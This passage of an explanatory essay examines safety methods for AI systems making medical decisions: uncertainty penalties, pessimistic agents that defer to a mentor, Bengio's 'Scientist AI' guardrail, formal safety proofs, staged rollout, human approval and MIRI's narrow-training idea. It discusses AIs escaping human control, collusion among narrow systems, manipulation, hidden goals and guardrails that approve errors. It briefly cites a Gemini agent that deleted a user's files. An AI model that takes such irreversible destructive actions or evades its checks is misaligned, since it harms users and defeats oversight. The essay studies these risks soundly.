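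The result also depends on the strength of the penalty, λ. If λ is below 0.6, the system recommends drug A even when A's uncertainty is estimated correctly. If usual care has a benefit of 3 and no uncertainty, it scores higher than both drugs when λ is above 4, so the system never recommends anything new.

Yu and colleagues prove that if u is never smaller than the simulator's true error, and λ is large enough, a policy's penalised score is never higher than its real value. A bad plan could then look worse than it is, but never better. The λ in one version of the proof is

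λ = γ × r_max / (1 − γ)

where r_max is the largest possible reward in one step and γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. If γ is 0.99 and r_max is 1, λ is 99. An error of one percentage point in the predicted probabilities would then cancel almost the whole of the largest reward. In practice, Yu and colleagues let the developer choose λ.

The method also cannot guarantee that u, the uncertainty estimate it uses as a penalty, is large enough. It trains several networks that each predict the next state and how noisy it will be, and uses the largest noise prediction as u. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the penalty as typically coming from disagreement among the networks. Disagreement is a better measure of missing knowledge, because predicted noise mainly reflects how much outcomes vary by chance. Penalising noise can therefore steer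 a system away from a well-understood drug just because its results vary.

Neither measure helps with the drug model that omitted severity. In its records, 72.5% of treated patients and 87% of untreated patients survived. Outcomes varied more among treated patients, so the noise penalty is larger for treatment. The error from limited data is also slightly larger, at 1.4 percentage points compared with 1.1 for no treatment. Pessimism therefore strengthens the case for withdrawing the drug, whatever the value of λ, even though the drug saves lives.

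The experimental evidence comes mostly from simulated robots. Yu and colleagues tested their penalised system on 12 datasets, and it beat the unpenalised method it builds on in 11 of them. The exception was a dataset in which half the data came from a fully trained hopping robot. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert performance, the penalised system scored 24, the unpenalised one 56, and a program that imitated the data 112. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also observes that the method often fails to match expert performance even when the data include it. This is a serious weakness for a hospital whose doctors already make good decisions.

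The penalty still allows useful new behaviour. In another test, the data came from a simulated animal that had learned only to run, and the new task was to jump while running. The penalised system scored more than twice as high as the best example in the data. A rule against all unfamiliar actions would have prevented this. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) has since adapted the method for real robots.

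### Assuming the worst and deferring to a mentor

A system can also be pessimistic by keeping many models of the world and choosing the plan that does best under the worst of them. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) analyses an idealised agent of this kind. The agent keeps its most probable models, adding them in order until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold, β. It then judges each plan by its lowest expected value under any of those models.

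Suppose the agent is considering a new drug and has three models:

| Model | Probability | Value of new drug | Value of usual care |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The drug works very well | 60% | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| The drug works fairly well | 36% | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| The drug is eventually fatal | 4% | 0 | 0.7 |

If β is 95%, the agent keeps the first two models and chooses the drug, because the drug's worst value under them is 0.8. If β is 97%, the agent also has to keep the third model, and it chooses usual care. An agent that averaged over the models would value the drug at 0.83 and choose it in both cases.

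Because such an agent has little reason to explore, Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, such as a doctor. At each step the agent estimates how well the mentor might do. If that estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case value is zero, the mentor chooses the action. They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while the chance that it defers falls towards zero.

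Their safety theorem covers events that have never happened in the agent's history. For any such event that a computer could recognise within certain limits, a high enough β makes the agent very unlikely to be the first to cause it. The designers don't have to know how to describe the event.

The proof pairs the true model of the world with a twin that is identical until the event happens, after which every reward is zero. The two make the same predictions up to that point, so no evidence can change the ratio of their probabilities, c. As long as the agent keeps the twin among its models, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent either does something else or asks the mentor. If w is the probability that the agent gives the true model at the start, then

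P(agent is the first to cause the event) ≤ (1 − β) / (c × w)

If w is one half and c is one in a thousand, keeping this chance below 1% requires a β of 99.9995%. An agent that pessimistic might rely on its mentor for a very long time. Cohen and Hutter can't put a limit on how long, because their results only describe how the agent performs eventually.

The theorem offers limited protection in medicine. The records already contain 40 deaths among severe patients after a doctor withheld the drug, so another such death would not be unprecedented. The theorem also applies equally to the first disaster and the first cure. The agent can still improve on its mentor by choosing more consistently among actions the mentor already takes. In one example from the paper, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between a good option and a worse one, and the agent learns to pick the good one more than half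 the time.

All these results require the true model to be among those the agent considers. Cohen and Hutter point out that the agent could consider every model a computer can simulate. That would make the assumption safe, but the calculation would be far too large to carry out. A practical system would have to consider far fewer models, and the proof would not apply if the true one were missing.

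The theory also assumes that the mentor's choices depend only on the history the agent has seen. This excludes a doctor who can see how ill a patient is when the agent cannot. Designers would have to extend the theory to allow for such a doctor, but the drug example shows why that could be worth doing. Suppose the system considers two explanations of its records: the drug is harmful, or doctors give it to the sickest patients.

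| Policy | Deaths if the drug is harmful | Deaths if doctors treat the sickest | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treat everyone | 27.5% | 17.5% | 27.5% |
| Treat no one | 13% | 25% | 25% |
| Let the doctors decide | 20.25% | 20.25% | 20.25% |

Letting the doctors decide has the best worst-case outcome. The records omit the doctors' reasons, but they accurately show how patients fare when doctors choose.

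### Predicting without acting

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a system that doesn't choose actions at all. They argue that an AI system could escape human control only if it combined intelligence, goals and the ability to act. Their "Scientist AI" would have no goals, and it could do nothing except estimate the probability of an answer Y to a question X. One part of it generates theories that explain the data, and the other averages their predictions:

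P(Y | X, data) = Σ P(Y | X, theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose two theories fit the data equally well, but one gives a 20% chance that a drug will cause liver failure and the other gives no chance. The Scientist AI would report 10%. Ordinary training might produce a system that uses only one of the theories, so it could report no risk.

The Scientist AI could also serve as a guardrail for a system that does act. It would estimate the chance of harm from each proposed action, and software would block the action if the estimate exceeded a threshold. Bengio and colleagues add that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it guards.

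A system that only predicts can still cause harm if people act on its predictions, as the drug model showed.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the theory further. In its design, the training data keep claims separate from facts. A note that a patient has no infection would become "a doctor wrote that the patient has no infection", and the predictor would have to estimate whether the doctor was right. This could help with health records, in which a patient with an unrecognised illness looks healthy. The paper sets out what this conversion must achieve but doesn't provide a finished method.

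The 2026 guardrail compares the risk of giving an answer with the risk of withholding it. It blocks the answer if

ln(odds of harm if it answers) − ln(odds of harm if it abstains)

is above a threshold. Suppose the answer is advice to withdraw the drug, and the hospital will carry on as before if it gets no advice. Without severity in the records, the predicted death rates are 13% with the advice and 20.25% without it. The difference is −0.53, so the guardrail lets the advice through. The true death rate after withdrawal is 25%, which would give a difference of +0.27, and a guardrail with a threshold of zero would have blocked the advice. A guardrail that learns from the same incomplete records can therefore approve the mistake it is meant to stop.

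Under the paper's main theorem, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of accuracy, and C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that both quantities are small but doesn't measure them in a working system.

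This theorem is mainly about predictors that underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many answers. Bengio and colleagues exclude mistakes that come from a lack of data, and they acknowledge that the theorem can't show whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards. The theorem therefore addresses hidden goals much more than incomplete models.

Never rewarding a predictor for the consequences of its answers is meant to avoid giving it an incentive to influence events, but it may also slow the correction of mistakes. The results of following the predictor's advice can enter the data only for a later round of training. If the advice were killing a hospital's patients, the hospital would have to notice and stop using it before then.

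### When every theory omits the same factor

Averaging over theories doesn't help if they all leave out severity, because they will all imply that the drug is harmful. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues try to avoid such omissions by allowing theories of any length, so that the system always considers at least one theory with a hidden cause.

The system may still give very little weight to the theory that includes severity. The design halves a theory's initial probability for every extra bit of information needed to describe it. If the theory that includes severity needs ten more bits than the theory that the drug is harmful, its starting odds relative to that theory are 1 to 1,024. Because both theories fit the records equally well, adding more patients would not change those odds.

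A medical system would probably do better with broad knowledge as well as health records. Doctors often give a treatment to the sickest patients, and a system that had learned this from other cases would need little extra information to suppose that the same was happening in its records.

Even then, an average might not be cautious enough. If the system gave the two theories equal weight, it would predict a death rate of 19% without the drug, which is below the 20.25% under the doctors' current choices. The guardrail would let the advice through unless the severity theory were more than 60% probable. A system that planned for the worst case would leave the decision to the doctors. For ambiguous safety instructions, Bengio and colleagues similarly recommend rejecting any action that is dangerous under a sufficiently plausible reading. Applying this rule to theories of the world would block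 the advice, but also many good ideas.

Bengio and colleagues also expect more computing power to bring the Scientist AI's answers closer to the correct average over theories, but it wouldn't supply the missing data on severity. The system could help most by reporting that two theories disagree and suggesting an experiment to choose between them, and they do intend it to help design experiments. But researchers have so far tried the underlying methods only on fairly short theories in particular fields, and don't know how well the methods will scale.

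### Proving that a system stays within limits

Engineers can sometimes prove that a system will never cross a limit, instead of estimating the chance of harm. Such a proof needs a model of the world and a precise statement of what must not happen. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed an approach called "guaranteed safe AI", which uses AI with an explicit world model to obtain safety guarantees (cited in Bengio and colleagues).

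Suppose a neural network controls a pump that gives a patient up to 10 mg of a drug every hour, and the body removes 20% of the drug between doses. Then

amount after next dose = 0.8 × amount now + dose

If a patient has at most 50 mg of the drug now, they can have at most 0.8 × 50 + 10 = 50 mg after the next dose. A patient who starts with none can therefore never have more than 50 mg, whatever doses the network chooses. If the drug is toxic only above 60 mg, the pump is provably safe.

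The proof is correct, but it assumes the patient has healthy kidneys. If the kidneys are failing and remove only 10% of the drug an hour, and the pump keeps giving the maximum dose, the amount in the body passes 60 mg at the ninth dose and continues to rise towards 100 mg.

Engineers could extend the proof to any patient who removes at least 10% of the drug an hour by limiting each dose to 6 mg. An ordinary patient would then never have more than 30 mg in the body, which might be too little to work. The wider proof would still not cover a hazard that isn't in the model, such as a toxic by-product that builds up while the amount of the drug stays low.

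Checking the system's assumptions while it runs helps limit the harm. Ma and colleagues recommend this for robots and self-driving cars, along with a separate safety filter that can change or reject each proposed action. In the pump example, the model predicts 34 mg of the drug after five maximum doses, but the patient with failing kidneys has 41 mg. A blood test could reveal the difference in time to stop the pump. But someone has to measure the right quantity, and Ma and colleagues warn that better-calibrated probabilities can't reveal a hazard that the model leaves out.

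Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that developers can trust a neural network only inside a provably safe guardrail. He compares the network to a program that multiplies numbers by looking up each answer in a huge table of unknown origin. Getting 120 answers right does not show that the rest of the table is correct. This seems too strong as a general claim about testing, because a random sample does support conclusions about other cases of the same kind, but it is a fair warning about unfamiliar cases.

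Worden also argues that the guardrail's world model must include people and society, since many of AI's harmful consequences involve human behaviour. The proof about the pump assumes that no nurse gives an extra dose by hand and that the patient hasn't taken the same drug at home. Including such behaviour would make the model much larger and its properties harder to prove. Worden wants engineers to write the model in conventional software or symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit rules, because they can't prove useful properties of a neural network.

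Proofs are also difficult in biology, because researchers often don't know the rules they would have to write down. In the tests on cells, complex models often failed to beat simple baselines at predicting the effect of changing a gene. A proof that relied on one of these models could not guarantee that a new drug was safe. Proving that a pump never exceeds a maximum dose is much more realistic than proving that a system always chooses the right treatment.

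### Smaller steps and human approval

A system can often reduce the possible damage by gathering information before it commits to an action. Ma and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car turning left where something may be hiding a pedestrian. The car could turn, adjust its timing, creep forward to see better, wait, or give up the turn. They recommend that it look again or wait, if it can do so safely, before any irreversible step. Their position paper has no experiments, so it doesn't measure how much harm this would prevent.

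Waiting can cause problems of its own. Ma and colleagues note that a car that keeps waiting can end up in a deadlock or provoke other drivers into behaving less predictably. A humanoid robot carrying a heavy load may have to regain its balance before it can safely stand still.

Asking for information can take little work if someone knows what to ask for. In the drug example, a doctor could read the notes of 100 treated and 100 untreated patients in about 33 hours, at ten minutes each. She would find that about 90 of the treated patients had severe disease, compared with about 10 of the untreated ones. That difference would be enough to make the hospital distrust the model, but neither she nor the system would look for it unless one of them suspected that severity mattered.

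A staged release can reveal an error even if nobody suspects its cause. Suppose the hospital withdraws the drug from only 100 patients at first. About 25 die, compared with the 13 the model predicted, and chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The hospital then rejects the advice after about five additional deaths. Withdrawing the drug from all 2,000 patients would have caused 95.

But caution leads to deaths when the advice is good. Suppose another 1,000 patients arrive while the hospital is waiting for these results. If the advice is wrong, following it would lead to about 48 extra deaths among them. If it is right, not following it would lead to about 73. On these figures, waiting saves lives on average only if the chance that the advice is right is below about 40%. The hospital would do better to estimate that chance from how often similar findings from health records have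 held up in randomised trials. It can't rely on the model's own estimate, which is close to 100%.

Reversible steps often take little extra work in software. If the Gemini agent had copied the user's files, checked the copies and only then deleted the originals, the user would have lost nothing even though the new folder didn't exist. But developers have to know which steps are reversible. Moving a file is usually reversible, but it wasn't in that case.

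Human approval takes time. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, checking them all takes 83 hours. Checking only the 1% that look irreversible takes 50 minutes. A tired or trusting reviewer may still approve a bad action, as clinicians may when they rely too heavily on a system's advice.

Cohen and Hutter point out that even an attentive mentor may not recognise that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, although she would never have chosen it herself. For example, letting a doctor choose the treatment may therefore be safer than asking her to approve the system's choice. But this gives up most of the system's speed and any treatments it would find that she wouldn't consider.

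### Teaching a system less on purpose

All these methods take the system's knowledge as given, but developers could also restrict what it learns. Bengio and colleagues suggest that an AI agent with narrow training and few available actions, such as one that only drives a car, might be safe enough to use. They add that some risk would remain because several narrow systems could collude.

*A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a more extreme version. MIRI expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone if developers build it with anything like current methods. In the note's hypothetical scheme, a weak AI would read medical papers and translate their facts into a special-purpose language. Developers would then train a second AI on those facts alone, because the papers themselves mention the wider world and reveal a lot about the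 people who wrote them.

The second AI would know about diseases and drugs but not about human psychology, programming or AI research. MIRI thinks those subjects are likely to make an AI dangerous sooner than medicine would. The second AI would presumably be less able to manipulate people without knowing psychology, and less able to improve itself without knowing how to program.

MIRI would rather nobody attempted the project. It expects that an AI that kept getting better at medicine would eventually work out much of what its developers had hidden, because medical facts are connected to facts about the rest of the world. The developers would have to stop at the first warning sign, and MIRI would trust very few people to do that.

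Another objection is that the weak AI would probably extract facts like the lower death rate of asthmatic patients in the pneumonia data. An AI that knew nothing about how patients and doctors behave would have no reason to suspect that better care explained the lower rate, and might conclude that asthma protects people from pneumonia.

Knowledge of people could help a system with bad goals to manipulate them, but a system with good goals needs some of that knowledge to interpret health records. Developers know roughly what is missing when gaps are deliberate rather than accidental, so they could keep the system away from decisions that depend on how people behave. However, the weak AI might also drop facts that nobody meant to remove.

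Narrow training seems better suited to proposing new drugs than to deciding which patients should get them. A laboratory can test a proposed drug on cells and animals before any patient takes it, so a wrong proposal mostly wastes time and money. A system that helps decide who goes to intensive care needs information about why some patients already go there.
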